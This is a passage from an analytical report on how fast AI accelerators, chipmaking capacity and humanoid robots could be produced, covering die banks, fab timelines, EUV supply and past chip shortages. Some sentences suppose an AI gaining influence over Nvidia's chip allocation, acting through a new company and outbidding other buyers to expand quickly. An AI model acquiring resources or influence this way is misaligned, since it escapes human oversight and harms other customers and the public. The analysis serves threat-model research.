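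Nvidia used a die bank on a large scale in 2023. Sales of phone and computer chips were weak, and the TSMC production lines that made both those chips and Nvidia's had fallen below 70% utilisation. Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia ordered many wafers for its H100 accelerator well before it could use them. TSMC started production immediately and kept the wafers in its die bank until packaging capacity became available.

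Using stored wafers shortened the remaining production time by about three months. But packaging capacity was scarce that year, so Nvidia could turn the dies into accelerators only as fast as TSMC could package them.

A die bank can also keep production going for years after new dies stop arriving. Huawei kept making its Ascend accelerators in 2024 and 2025 largely from stored dies made by TSMC, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

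Stored dies help only the company that controls them. Only Nvidia can sell accelerators made from Nvidia's dies, so an outside buyer benefits only if Nvidia chooses to serve that buyer first. An AI that could influence how Nvidia allocated its stock would be in a much stronger position than one with the same money but no such influence.

Finished chips in a warehouse save even more time. When Huang gave his nine-month estimate, Nvidia already had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in stock, and it soon ordered 300,000 more, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Adds 300K H20 Orders on China Demand Surge* (2025). A customer with an export licence could have received a stored chip within weeks, while a new order would have taken most of a year. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 of its more powerful H200s in stock at the end of 2025, seven times the sample order.

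### Timing the 100,000 accelerators

The sample order is small compared with TSMC's output. Nvidia's current GPUs have two large processor dies each. If these are about the size of the H100's, 814 square millimetres, about 60 fit on a wafer. Epoch AI puts the usual share of good dies for advanced chips at 50% to 85%, so each wafer yields 30 to 51 good dies. The order's 200,000 dies would need 4,000 to 7,000 wafers. TSMC was on course to make 180,000 3 nm wafers a month by the fourth quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026). At that rate, the order would use 2% to 4% of a month's production.

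Packaging would take a larger share of monthly capacity, but still a small one. The combined area of two processor dies and eight memory stacks suggests that about 13 packages fit on a CoWoS wafer, so the order would need roughly 8,000 wafers. Epoch AI expects capacity of 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. At either stage, the size of the order adds only days to the total lead time.

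Suppose first that the buyer has priority everywhere, including first claim on memory that other customers have already ordered. Wafer processing would then take perhaps five to nine weeks. The lower part of that range assumes that raw process time makes up 24 to 40 of the usual 120 days and that a hot lot takes 1.4 times its raw process time, as in the SMT2020 simulation. The upper end assumes 80 layers at 0.8 days each.

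An ordinary buyer has to wait for a production slot. Culpium's six months between payment and production is the shortest likely wait. In early 2026, analysts said TSMC's 3 nm production was sold out well into 2027, and the booking period for 2 nm was approaching six quarters, or 78 weeks. The table uses six months and 78 weeks as the ends of the range.

| Stage | Buyer with priority | Ordinary buyer, late 2026 |
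|---|---|---|
| Masks | None needed | None needed |
| Wait for a production slot | 0 weeks | 26–78 weeks |
| Wafer processing | 5–9 weeks | 12–17 weeks |
| Wafer test and cutting | 1 week | 1–4 weeks |
| HBM production | Taken from stock | In parallel, during the wait for a slot |
| Packaging and final test | 6 weeks | 6–10 weeks |
| Boards and racks (assumed) | 4 weeks | 4–8 weeks |
| Shipping, installation and burn-in (assumed) | 2 weeks | 2–4 weeks |
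| **Total** | **18–22 weeks** | **51–121 weeks** |

A buyer with priority would have working accelerators in 4 to 5 months, while an ordinary buyer would have them in 12 to 28 months. Most of the difference comes from waiting for a production slot.

The shorter time depends heavily on finding finished memory. If the memory maker had to start from blank wafers at its normal speed, HBM would take at least 26 weeks and the total would rise to about 38. Enough finished memory for 100,000 accelerators probably exists at any given time. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and under Epoch AI's central assumptions, about $1.4 billion of this was HBM for its GPUs. That is $14,000 for each accelerator in the order, while Epoch AI estimates that an entire H200 costs $3,480 to manufacture. But the memory would have to be the right type, since new accelerators often use a new generation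 of HBM.

If the buyer also controlled a suitable die bank, it could skip wafer processing and testing and finish in about 12 weeks. Starting with finished accelerators from a warehouse would leave only the six weeks for racks and installation.

An ordinary buyer might also wait less time than the table suggests. Most buyers order from Nvidia, not TSMC, and Nvidia reserves production long before it knows who will receive each chip. In early 2026, it told investors that it had enough stock and supply commitments to cover shipments into 2027. A buyer who obtained part of that supply would wait in Nvidia's queue. That wait could be shorter than the wait for a new production slot at TSMC, but only because another customer would get its accelerators later.

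## How long it takes to add chipmaking capacity

If an order exceeds what existing fabs can make, the buyer has to wait for new ones. The sample order is far too small to require new fabs. An order a thousand times as large, for 100 million accelerators, would need 4 to 7 million wafers, or roughly two to three years of TSMC's entire 3 nm output at 180,000 wafers a month. A smaller order could also require new fabs if TSMC refused to take production slots away from other customers.

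In April 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, or three to five in total, according to SemiWiki. He was talking about Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build, so he had a commercial reason to stress the difficulty. In July, in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said that a new generation of chips takes five to seven years, including the time to develop the technology. Both times he said there were no shortcuts.

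### The stages of a new fab

Builders first put up the fab's shell and fit out the cleanroom, where the air is heavily filtered because dust ruins chips. Technicians then install and calibrate the machines. Rapidus needs more than 200 of them for its 2 nm line, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Rapidus targets mass 2nm chip production in 2027, quadruples capacity ramp up*. Next, engineers qualify the process by running test wafers and adjusting the machines until the chips meet their specification. During the final stage, the yield ramp, the fab starts more wafers each month.

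| Stage | Time | Overlaps with |
|---|---|---|
| Shell and cleanroom | Up to about 15 months at Rapidus | Ordering machines and training engineers |
| Machine delivery and installation | 3 to 4 months for one EUV machine, more than a year for all of Rapidus's machines | Test wafers on the first machines |
| Process qualification | Up to a year for a process the company already uses, over two years at Rapidus | Installation of the remaining machines |
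| Yield ramp | About a year | Installation of machines for higher volume |

The one to two years Wei gives for the ramp probably cover both qualification and the yield ramp. Rapidus plans to go from 6,000 wafers a month to 25,000 within a year of starting production. At 25,000 wafers a month and the yields assumed for the sample order, it could make that order's processor dies in five to eight days.

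Output of a new generation of chips can grow gradually after volume production begins. TSMC started volume production of its 2 nm chips in the last quarter of 2025. They accounted for 3% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, and TSMC expects to more than double its yearly 2 nm capacity in 2027.

### Hokkaido, Arizona and Kumamoto

Rapidus broke ground in Hokkaido in September 2023. Its chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, said in the talk Converge Digest covered that the first EUV machine arrived in December 2024 and made its first test exposure in April 2025, and that the first lot of wafers followed in June. The company therefore took 21 months to go from breaking ground to its first wafers.

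Rapidus is due to begin mass production in the second half of Japan's fiscal 2027, between October 2027 and March 2028. That is 27 to 33 months after its first wafers, and more than half of the project's total time. Some of this time goes on installing the remaining machines, and Rapidus has also had to look for money and customers. Even so, the long wait after a quick start suggests that constructing the building was easier than reaching mass production.

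TSMC's second fab in Arizona will use a 3 nm process that the company already runs in Taiwan. Builders had finished the fab by April 2026, according to Focus Taiwan. In December 2025, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025) cited a Nikkei report that machines would start to arrive between July and September 2026. The article added that qualifying the lines and ramping up production can take up to a year after installation. In October 2026, TSMC said that installation was under way and that production would begin in the third quarter of 2027, according to the Chinese transcript in 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026).

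On that schedule, Arizona will need about a year to go from its first machines to production, compared with about three for Rapidus. Focus Taiwan (2026) reported in January that TSMC had planned to start production in 2028 but brought the date forward after American customers urged it to hurry.

TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, began mass production in December 2024, and Wei later said its yield was good, according to TrendForce. The fab makes 12 to 28 nm chips for cars and industry, several generations behind those in current accelerators. TSMC broke ground on a second Kumamoto fab in 2025 and plans to start production there in 2028, about three years later. It has changed the planned process twice, first to 4 nm and then to 3 nm, according to Tom's Hardware.

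TSMC's newest plan is faster than any of these. In October 2026 it announced an additional 3 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan, with production planned for the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. Work on the site may have begun before the announcement, and TSMC has experienced staff in Tainan, where it is already adding another 3 nm fab. The date is a target, but it suggests that a company repeating a process it knows well can add a fab in less than three years.

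TSMC can also raise 3 nm output without a new building. It is converting machines from its 5 nm lines and sharing capacity between its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines. This gets 3 nm chips to buyers sooner than a new building would, but each converted machine reduces 5 nm capacity.

### Lithography machines

A new fab for advanced chips needs EUV machines, which only ASML makes. In July 2026, the company said it could make about 65 standard machines that year (ASML, 2026). It planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027, to about 85, and was looking into another 30% increase for 2028, to about 110. These figures exclude the newer High-NA machines, which can print finer features but aren't in TSMC's plans until 2030.

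In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). ASML is now looking for an increase of more than 30% in 2028, and some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. The company sold 113 new lithography machines of all types in the third quarter, up from 86 in the second.

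ASML's order book gives a rough idea of the lead time for EUV machines. In July, Fouquet said that ASML had nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and many for 2028, as quoted in the investor newsletter *asml q2 2026* (expansestocks, 2026). Lapedus, in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, also describes the 85 machines for 2027 as nearly fully booked. A new customer who ordered in December 2026 would therefore probably wait until at least 2028, a lead time of more than a year and quite possibly two or three.

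A buyer at the head of the queue would get a machine much sooner, since ASML finishes one every five or six days at a rate of 65 a year. If installation went as it did at Rapidus, the buyer could make a first exposure three to four months after delivery. But a fab that needed 20 machines would take up almost four months of world output.

ASML has raised its near-term production plans only slightly despite very strong demand. In April it planned at least 60 machines for 2026 and at least 80 for 2027, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Three months later, it planned about five more for each year.

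The supply of parts may limit ASML's expansion. Carl Zeiss supplies its optics, Trumpf its lasers and VDL its mechanical systems, according to expansestocks, which argues that such specialised suppliers are hard to scale up but gives no figures for how long they would need. Floor space does not seem to be the problem, since ASML aims to expand without new cleanrooms, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

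Chipmakers can get some extra output by upgrading their existing machines. ASML's revenue from service and upgrades reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter, more than the company had forecast, because so many customers wanted upgrades. New machines are also getting faster. MarketBeat's summary of the April presentation lists a model specified at 260 wafers an hour and a more powerful light source that should allow about 330 by 2031.

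TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its own expansion, because it plans capacity with its machine suppliers well in advance. By October it was calling equipment supply tight, but it did not cut its plans. The shortage therefore falls hardest on newcomers, such as an AI acting through a new company.

### Know-how

A company with a finished fab and all the right machines still needs people who can run them. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee imagines that everyone who works in the chip industry disappears, while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because much of what the workers knew was tacit knowledge, which people learn on the job and rarely write down. For example, Lee says thousands of people in Taiwan each know details such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine.

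Cotra replies that AI developers will have trained their systems to do this work before the question arises, because automating it is profitable. She also replies that AIs may become so good at learning in general that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve quickly by trial and error.

Rapidus is a partial test of how fast newcomers can learn. It started from a 2 nm process that IBM had announced in 2021, and in 2023 and 2024 it sent more than 150 engineers to IBM's site in Albany, New York, to learn it. About 80 later returned to Hokkaido to adapt the process for production. Rapidus had working transistors less than three years after its founding, but in November 2026 it was reportedly still struggling with memory cells. Know-how was clearly a limit even with IBM's teaching. Lee's scenario has no teacher, so the Rapidus case cannot show whether decades is a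 reasonable estimate.

Cotra's point about training depends on who has the data. TSMC and its suppliers could train an AI on their own fault records and machine settings, and could record what their engineers do. An AI without access to that data would have much less to learn from. Lee accepts that some AI might already have all the information by then.

Lee is less sure that automating fab workers would be profitable. He suspects that machines already do most of the routine work, leaving people with jobs such as repairs. Cotra replies that most of the benefit would come from building more fabs, because TSMC is not expanding fast enough for the demand she expects. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but says he does not know the industry well enough to have a strong view. If Cotra is right about the incentive, chipmakers may remove much of the know-how limit themselves for commercial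 reasons.

Her point about trial and error is harder to assess because each trial in a fab takes a long time. If a wafer takes 120 days, engineers can complete only about three rounds of experiments a year, with each round building on the last. With top priority and a cycle time of five to nine weeks, they could complete six to ten.

Engineers can save time by trying many settings at once on different wafers, and by stopping a wafer early if they only need to test its lowest layers. Rapidus's first transistors took 24 days, which would allow about 15 rounds of experiments a year. An AI that chose better experiments and learned more from each one would need fewer rounds, but it would still have to wait for the wafers in each round.

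### What faster thinking could shorten

Design work has the most to gain because much of it already happens on computers. Nvidia's Tim Costa said in early 2026 that its software could speed up lithography calculations by up to 70 times, and that design simulations at TSMC ran 100 times faster, according to Tom's Hardware. A few months later, Wei still said a new generation of chips takes five to seven years. Either these calculations took up little of the total time, or growing complexity offset the time saved.

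AI could also make fault-finding and yield learning much faster. Engineers have to work out which of more than a thousand steps caused a defect, and an AI could search far more measurements than a person can. Rapidus feeds data from every wafer into AI models and expects this to speed up yield learning, but outsiders cannot check whether it does without a yield figure.

Thinking faster would do little to speed up the physical work. An AI could plan a cleanroom in an afternoon, but people or robots would still have to build it. More workers and longer shifts would help up to a point. EUV optics need mirrors polished to almost atomic smoothness, and a better way to make them would probably require new equipment, which someone would also have to build.

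Rapidus's dates suggest that perfect know-how could roughly halve the time from breaking ground on a fab to finishing its first sellable wafers. The company started its first wafers 21 months after breaking ground and plans to have sellable ones after 49 to 54 months. If it had already known exactly how to make the chips, and a wafer took the usual four months, it could have finished sellable wafers after about 25 months. However, the fab would have started with only some of its machines, so its output would have been proportionally small.

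TSMC has less to gain when it repeats a process it already knows. In Arizona, production starts only about a year after the first machines arrive, and that includes installing them and waiting months for wafers. Most of the remaining delay is in construction and machine supply, and an AI would need more labour and parts to speed those up.

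## How chip supply responded to the demand surges since 2020

A new fab takes years to build, but chipmakers can respond to a surge in orders in other ways in the meantime. Three surges since 2020 show how well these work: one for almost every kind of chip during the pandemic, one for AI accelerators from 2023, and one for memory in 2025 and 2026. Each time, some buyers would have paid far more than the usual price to get chips sooner.

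### The shortage of 2020 to 2023

The pandemic raised demand for electronics while factory fires, winter storms, power shortages and COVID-19 shutdowns held back production, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022). The department received more than 150 responses from chipmakers and their customers. Median demand for the chips that buyers highlighted was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019.

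The average chip lead time was 12.7 weeks in October 2019, according to Susquehanna, an investment firm, as reported by TechSpot. Tassel and colleagues give 22 weeks for October 2021, then a record. Susquehanna's figure reached 27.1 weeks in May 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Chip Delivery Times Fall by a Day as Companies See Some Relief*. It had fallen only to about 24 weeks by December, according to SemiMedia's *Chip lead times were significantly shortened in December 2022* (2023). Bain & Company's *The Chip Shortage Recovery Has Turned a Corner*, which uses different data, gives a higher peak of 36 weeks in January 2022 and 27 weeks a year later.

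Lead times can rise this much when demand modestly exceeds output for long enough. An increase from 12.7 to 27.1 weeks means the backlog grew by about 14 weeks' worth of output. If that took two years, orders exceeded output by an average of 14%.

Chipmakers' quickest response was to run their fabs harder. The Commerce Department says utilisation stayed above 90% from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021. That left little room to raise output further, since a fab at 90% can add at most 11%, and its queues lengthen steeply as utilisation rises. Chipmakers also spent more on new capacity. They had never invested more than $115 billion in a year before 2021, and their US trade association expected nearly $150 billion in 2021 and more in 2022. The earliest of the new projects were due to start production in the second half of 2022.

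Meanwhile, the median buyer's stock of the scarcest chips fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021, so a two- or three-week shutdown at an overseas chip plant could stop an American factory. Carmakers closed production lines and furloughed workers. The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that the shortage would reduce the industry's output by 7.7 million vehicles that year.

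The chipmakers' own reported inventories never fell that low. EmbeddedRelated plotted the figures for eight large suppliers of car and industrial chips, and none dropped below 75 days. But inventory figures include unfinished wafers, which carmakers can't use, and at Renesas, another large supplier, these made up most of the total.

Chip lead times shortened largely because demand from other customers slowed. Susquehanna analyst Chris Rolland pointed to weaker demand for phones and personal computers, according to Bloomberg's *Chip Delivery Times Shrank in August, But Some Shortages Drag On* (2022). Chips for consumer electronics became oversupplied, while many car and industrial chips still had long lead times in early 2023. The idle phone-chip lines did little to help carmakers because their scarcest chips were made on older production lines.

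### Why old-generation capacity did not grow

The scarcest chips were simple ones. Many were microcontrollers made on 40 to 250 nm processes. These small processors run things like car windows and medical devices. Chipmakers had known how to make them for decades, so a lack of know-how didn't cause the shortage.

The obstacle was that new machines could not compete on cost with old ones. According to an EmbeddedRelated article on the industry's economics, a 1996 estimate put machines at 80% of the cost of a new fab, and chipmakers usually spread the cost of a machine over four or five years. Once a fab's machines are paid off, only its running costs remain.

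Suppose a wafer costs $700 to process on an old line, and a new line doing the same work must also recover $800 per wafer for its machines. The new line loses money at any price below $1,500, while owners of old lines can charge $800 and still make a profit. Customers might well pay $1,500 during a shortage, but the new line would take two or three years to open and would then need customers willing to pay that price for several more years.

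Chipmakers would therefore have wanted a customer to guarantee the cost, but few customers offered to. Ford and General Motors did announce partnerships with chipmakers in November 2021. TSMC's first Kumamoto fab, whose customers include carmakers, began mass production two and a half years after lead times peaked.

The car-chip shortage is weak evidence about what a very determined buyer could achieve, because a buyer who promised to pay for new production lines whatever happened to prices would have removed the chipmakers' main objection to building them. That buyer would still have had to wait for the machines, since equipment for older kinds of chips was already hard to obtain before 2020.

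### How over-ordering turns a shortage into a glut

During a shortage, some orders exceed real use. When deliveries slow, buyers order further ahead and try to build up stock, and each supplier does the same with its own suppliers. Small changes in final sales then cause large swings in orders at the far end of the supply chain, which economists call the bullwhip effect.

For example, suppose a carmaker uses 100 chips a week and keeps one week's supply in stock. With a lead time of 12 weeks, it needs 1,200 chips on order at any time. The lead time then rises to 26 weeks, and the carmaker decides to hold six weeks' supply for safety, while still building the same number of cars.

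| | Before the shortage | During the shortage | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on order | 1,200 | 2,600 | 1,200 |
| Chips in stock | 100 | 600 | 100 |
| Total | 1,300 | 3,200 | 1,300 |

To go from 1,300 to 3,200, the carmaker has to order 1,900 more chips than it uses. If it does this over 13 weeks, it orders 3,200 chips instead of the usual 1,300, and its supplier sees demand rise to almost two and a half times the old level. The extra orders add to the backlog, which makes lead times longer still and gives other buyers a reason to order more too.

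When the lead time returns to 12 weeks, the carmaker has 1,900 chips too many and can stop ordering for 19 weeks. A chipmaker that built a fab to meet the earlier orders now has nothing to make in it.

Rolland still pointed to over-ordering and inventory building in September 2022. By mid-2023, TSMC's 5 nm lines were partly idle. Chipmakers know this pattern of over-ordering followed by idle capacity well, and it is one reason they hesitate to expand when orders jump. A lead time quoted at the height of a shortage therefore partly reflects orders that buyers will later cancel or stop placing, so a very long wait can disappear in less time than it takes to build a factory.

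### Packaging for AI accelerators

The next surge began after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In July 2023, Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia's H100 accelerator would remain sold out until the first quarter of 2024, even though Nvidia was raising production towards more than 400,000 a quarter.

The slump in phones and computers left plenty of processor wafers, but packaging and HBM were in short supply. AI chips already accounted for most of the demand for both, so the slump didn't free up capacity, and AI companies had used all the slack by the end of March 2023. TSMC could borrow some equipment from another type of packaging, used mainly for phone processors, because both types shared steps such as plating and grinding. It had also just opened a packaging plant with room for perhaps a million wafers a year, but the plant still lacked most of its machines.

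By the end of 2023, customers were waiting 8 to 11 months for Nvidia's AI GPUs. By early 2024 the wait had fallen to three or four months, according to UBS analysts cited in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's supply chain has 'massive improvement' in AI GPU deliveries*. The article credits TSMC's extra packaging capacity and adds that US export restrictions on China had freed production for other customers.

Extra capacity can explain only part of such a quick drop. Epoch AI uses the estimates below for TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The upper estimate for 2026 and the plan for 2028 come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a translated news summary. The 2027 figure is an industry rumour reported in Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026).

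| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | About 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | About 1.9 times |
| 2026 | 90,000–130,000 | 1.3 to 1.9 times |
| 2027 (rumoured) | At least 200,000 | At least 1.5 times |
| 2028 (planned) | 260,000 | Up to 1.3 times |

If capacity grew steadily during 2024, it was only about a quarter higher in February than at the end of December. For the wait to fall from around nine months to three and a half, the backlog would also have had to shrink by more than half. The lost Chinese orders probably account for some of that drop. Buyers may also have cancelled duplicate orders once deliveries sped up, as the bullwhip effect would predict.

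TSMC's packaging capacity has grown to between six and ten times its 2023 level, but demand has grown so much that capacity is short again. UBS had taken the shorter waits as a sign that growth in Nvidia's AI GPUs was close to its peak. In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive called capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). By October, TSMC was considering a price rise of up to 20%, according to *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (Tom's Hardware), though the company has not confirmed this.

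Packaging lines are quicker to add than fabs for advanced chips, partly because they do not need EUV machines. In July 2026 the lead time for packaging equipment was at least seven to nine months, and in October it was about eight. A company with an empty cleanroom, as TSMC had in 2023, can therefore expect extra output roughly a year after ordering the machines.

### Memory in 2025 and 2026

The third surge has hit ordinary electronics hardest. AI data centres need HBM for their accelerators, and they also use large amounts of standard DRAM, the working memory in any computer, and NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off. Phones and personal computers also need DRAM and NAND flash.

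The market research firm IDC estimated in December 2026 that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders account for about half of available DRAM and NAND capacity (summarised in Gangwar 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). Data centres were already large customers before the surge, so not all of that capacity was diverted from phone and computer makers.

The remaining buyers want memory badly enough to pay much higher prices. The average price of DRAM rose by 47% and that of NAND by 63% in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). Phone makers passed on the cost, and IDC expects the average phone to cost 28.7% more in 2026 than in 2025. It expects phone shipments to fall by 14% in 2026 and a further 12.6% in 2027, and personal computer shipments to fall by 13.9% and then 11.2%.

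In November 2025, IDC forecast that phone shipments would fall by 0.9% in 2026. Three months later, it forecast a 12.9% drop, according to a timeline in Hetzscholdt's *Demand destruction is now measurable* (2026). Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were 22% lower than a year earlier, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

New fabs will take much longer to help. IDC expects the three largest memory makers (SK hynix, Samsung and Micron) and Chinese producers such as CXMT to expand capacity in 2028. It expects some relief in the second half of that year, nearly three years after the forecasts collapsed. Even then, most of the new capacity is likely to go first to AI and server customers, who pay more. Gangwar also mentions industry sources who expect the shortage to last until 2029 or 2030.

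The bullwhip effect could end the shortage sooner. TechSpot says some data-centre companies have secured chips before they have the power or buildings to use them, which resembles the stockpiling of 2021. But many current orders are long-term agreements, which should be harder to cancel than ordinary orders.

### How much production AI buyers could still divert

A buyer who wants more accelerators before new factories open has to take production away from other uses. If AI already uses a share s of the supply of an input, this can multiply AI's supply of that input by at most 1/s.

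Epoch AI estimated these shares for the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It started from the number of chips each company sold in 2025, added the growth in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories, and calculated the wafers, packaging and memory required. It then compared the result with world supply, allowing for manufacturing time. The table also includes IDC's estimate for memory of all kinds.

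| Input | Share already going to AI | Largest possible increase from diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers, 3 to 5 nm (2025) | About 12% | About 8 times |
| CoWoS packaging (2025) | Over 90% | About 1.1 times |
| HBM, by value (2025) | Over 90% | About 1.1 times |
| All DRAM and NAND (late 2026) | About half | About 2 times |

Epoch AI concluded that packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were the main limits on AI chip production in 2025. The larger AI chip designers used 12% of processor wafers. Smaller AI chip designers used some of the other 88%, but a large share went into phones and computers and could have been shifted to AI chips.

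That reserve has since shrunk. If AI's use of processor wafers grew as fast as CoWoS capacity, AI would use roughly a fifth of them in 2026, or somewhat less if the total supply also grew. Wafers are now scarce too, unlike in 2023. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that TSMC was short of all three, and that Nvidia and Apple had most of the capacity.

An ordinary buyer therefore faces a queue for every input. A buyer with the power to take wafers from phone makers would still run out of packaging capacity first. Epoch AI estimates the 2025 supply of advanced wafers at 3.2 to 3.5 million. The sample order needs 4,000 to 7,000 wafers, so that supply is enough for about 45 to 90 million accelerators a year. The order would also need about 8,000 CoWoS wafers, so a packaging capacity of 100,000 to 130,000 wafers a month would be enough for only 15 to 20 million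 accelerators a year. The remaining processors would have to be stored unpackaged in a die bank.

HBM has more room to grow than the 90% figure suggests, because memory makers can switch some of their capacity from phone and computer memory to HBM wafers. They would still need more equipment to stack the chips. Micron estimated that the HBM market was worth $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, although some of that growth may come from higher prices.

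The phone slump also frees processor wafers, because makers that cannot afford to build as many phones need fewer processors. Wang (2026), in *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%*, forecasts that shipments of mobile processors will fall by nearly 20% in 2026. But most of the lost phone shipments are cheap Android models, which mostly use processors from older production lines. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, and Apple's shipments to fall by only 2.8% in 2027. Few of the freed wafers are therefore likely to suit the newest accelerators.

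### How fast each response worked

The three surges suggest an order in which extra supply arrives, but they also contain exceptions to it.

| Response | Time to take effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Running fabs harder | Almost at once | Utilisation above 90% from mid-2020, with at most 11% more output to gain |
| Diverting production | About 3 to 9 months | Phone forecasts cut sharply within three months, and shipments down 22% within a year |
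| Adding packaging lines | About 1 to 2 years | CoWoS capacity up 2.6 times in 2024 and 1.9 times in 2025 |
| Building fabs | About 3 years or more | Memory relief due in late 2028, car-chip fab in Kumamoto open after the shortage had eased |

Chipmakers could divert capacity quickly only between products made on the same machines. TSMC could use lines that phone companies had left idle to make Nvidia's processors, but not car microcontrollers, which rely on older technology. There is also little left to divert once the favoured customer has nearly all the capacity, as in chip packaging.

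Extra packaging capacity arrived within one to two years, but the shortage soon returned because AI companies ordered more accelerators as soon as they could get them. In 2024 the wait fell before most of the new packaging capacity existed, so the first relief came from a smaller backlog.

Falling demand did at least as much as new supply to end the first shortage. An AI trying to expand as fast as possible would not cut its own orders, but, like Nvidia in 2023, it could benefit when other customers cut theirs. With enough money, it could also outbid other customers, as data-centre companies have done for memory. Buying on that scale would raise phone prices, and the public would notice the increase long before it knew who was buying the chips.

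## How fast robots and their parts can be made

Humanoid robots are much easier to make than accelerators. Their factories do not need EUV machines, and even their precision gears have tolerances in micrometres rather than nanometres. But the industry is still tiny, so a buyer who wants many humanoids has little production to divert and must wait for suppliers to expand.

In April 2026 Denain and Rivière estimated how fast that expansion could go if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They looked at current growth and at past emergencies that required fast increases in production, then separately worked out how many factories and parts the robots would need. They assumed that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers would run the expansion, without superintelligent AI or robots that build robots. Their estimates therefore apply better to an AI that orders from existing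 companies than to one with its own robot workforce.

### Robot output in 2025 and 2026

Denain and Rivière estimate output in 2025 as follows, with doubling times based on the trend since 2022:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | About 8 years |
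| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | About 3.5 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | About 2.7 years |

The humanoid trend is a poor basis for forecasts, partly because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Also, most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots could do little useful work. The trend for quadrupeds is more reliable, since customers already use them for inspection and security.

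Humanoid output nevertheless stayed close to the trend in 2026. Makers shipped about 19,100 worldwide in the first half of the year, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). That is a 3.7-fold increase, compared with the fourfold increase that doubling every six months would give. The article gives a projection of 60,000 for the whole year.

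Chinese officials give much higher figures. The head of a national industry group said that China alone shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, but the group did not disclose how it counted them (China Economic Net, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). An industry ministry official expects production to pass 100,000 in 2026 and said it had exceeded 40,000 by the end of June (Zhang Jiaqi, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*, 2026). If the ministry's June figure covers all the humanoids China had ever built, not just those built in 2026, it would be much closer to the lower counts.

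The totals also mix very different machines. PrimeBot, a subsidiary of a company that the robot maker AgiBot controls, built 5,000 consumer robots in the two weeks to 8 November 2026, a pace of about 130,000 a year (Zhang 2026, *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*). But these robots, which start at about $3,000, could not replace a maintenance worker. Yicai Global's *China’s Swancor Hits Limit Up as Robot Output Reaches 10,000 Units* lists their main uses as companionship, education and recording.

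Makers produce far fewer full-size humanoids. UBTech, a Chinese company that supplies factories, sold 921 in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026). It had said it could make more than 6,000 a year by the end of 2025, so it was selling at less than a third of that rate. Unless UBTech was delaying deliveries until the second half, something other than factory space was limiting its sales.

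AgiBot, the largest maker by shipments, finished its 15,000th robot in late June, less than three months after its 10,000th, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026). It had made 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). AgiBot made roughly 5,000 robots in each of two consecutive quarters, so its output was not doubling every six months.

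In the United States, Figure AI went from building one robot a day to one an hour in 120 days and expected to build about 55 a week, according to the website CNMRA. Lambert (2026), citing The Information, reports in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that Tesla went from building a few dozen Optimus robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 to several hundred a week in August. Tesla aims to exceed 1,000 a week by the end of the year.

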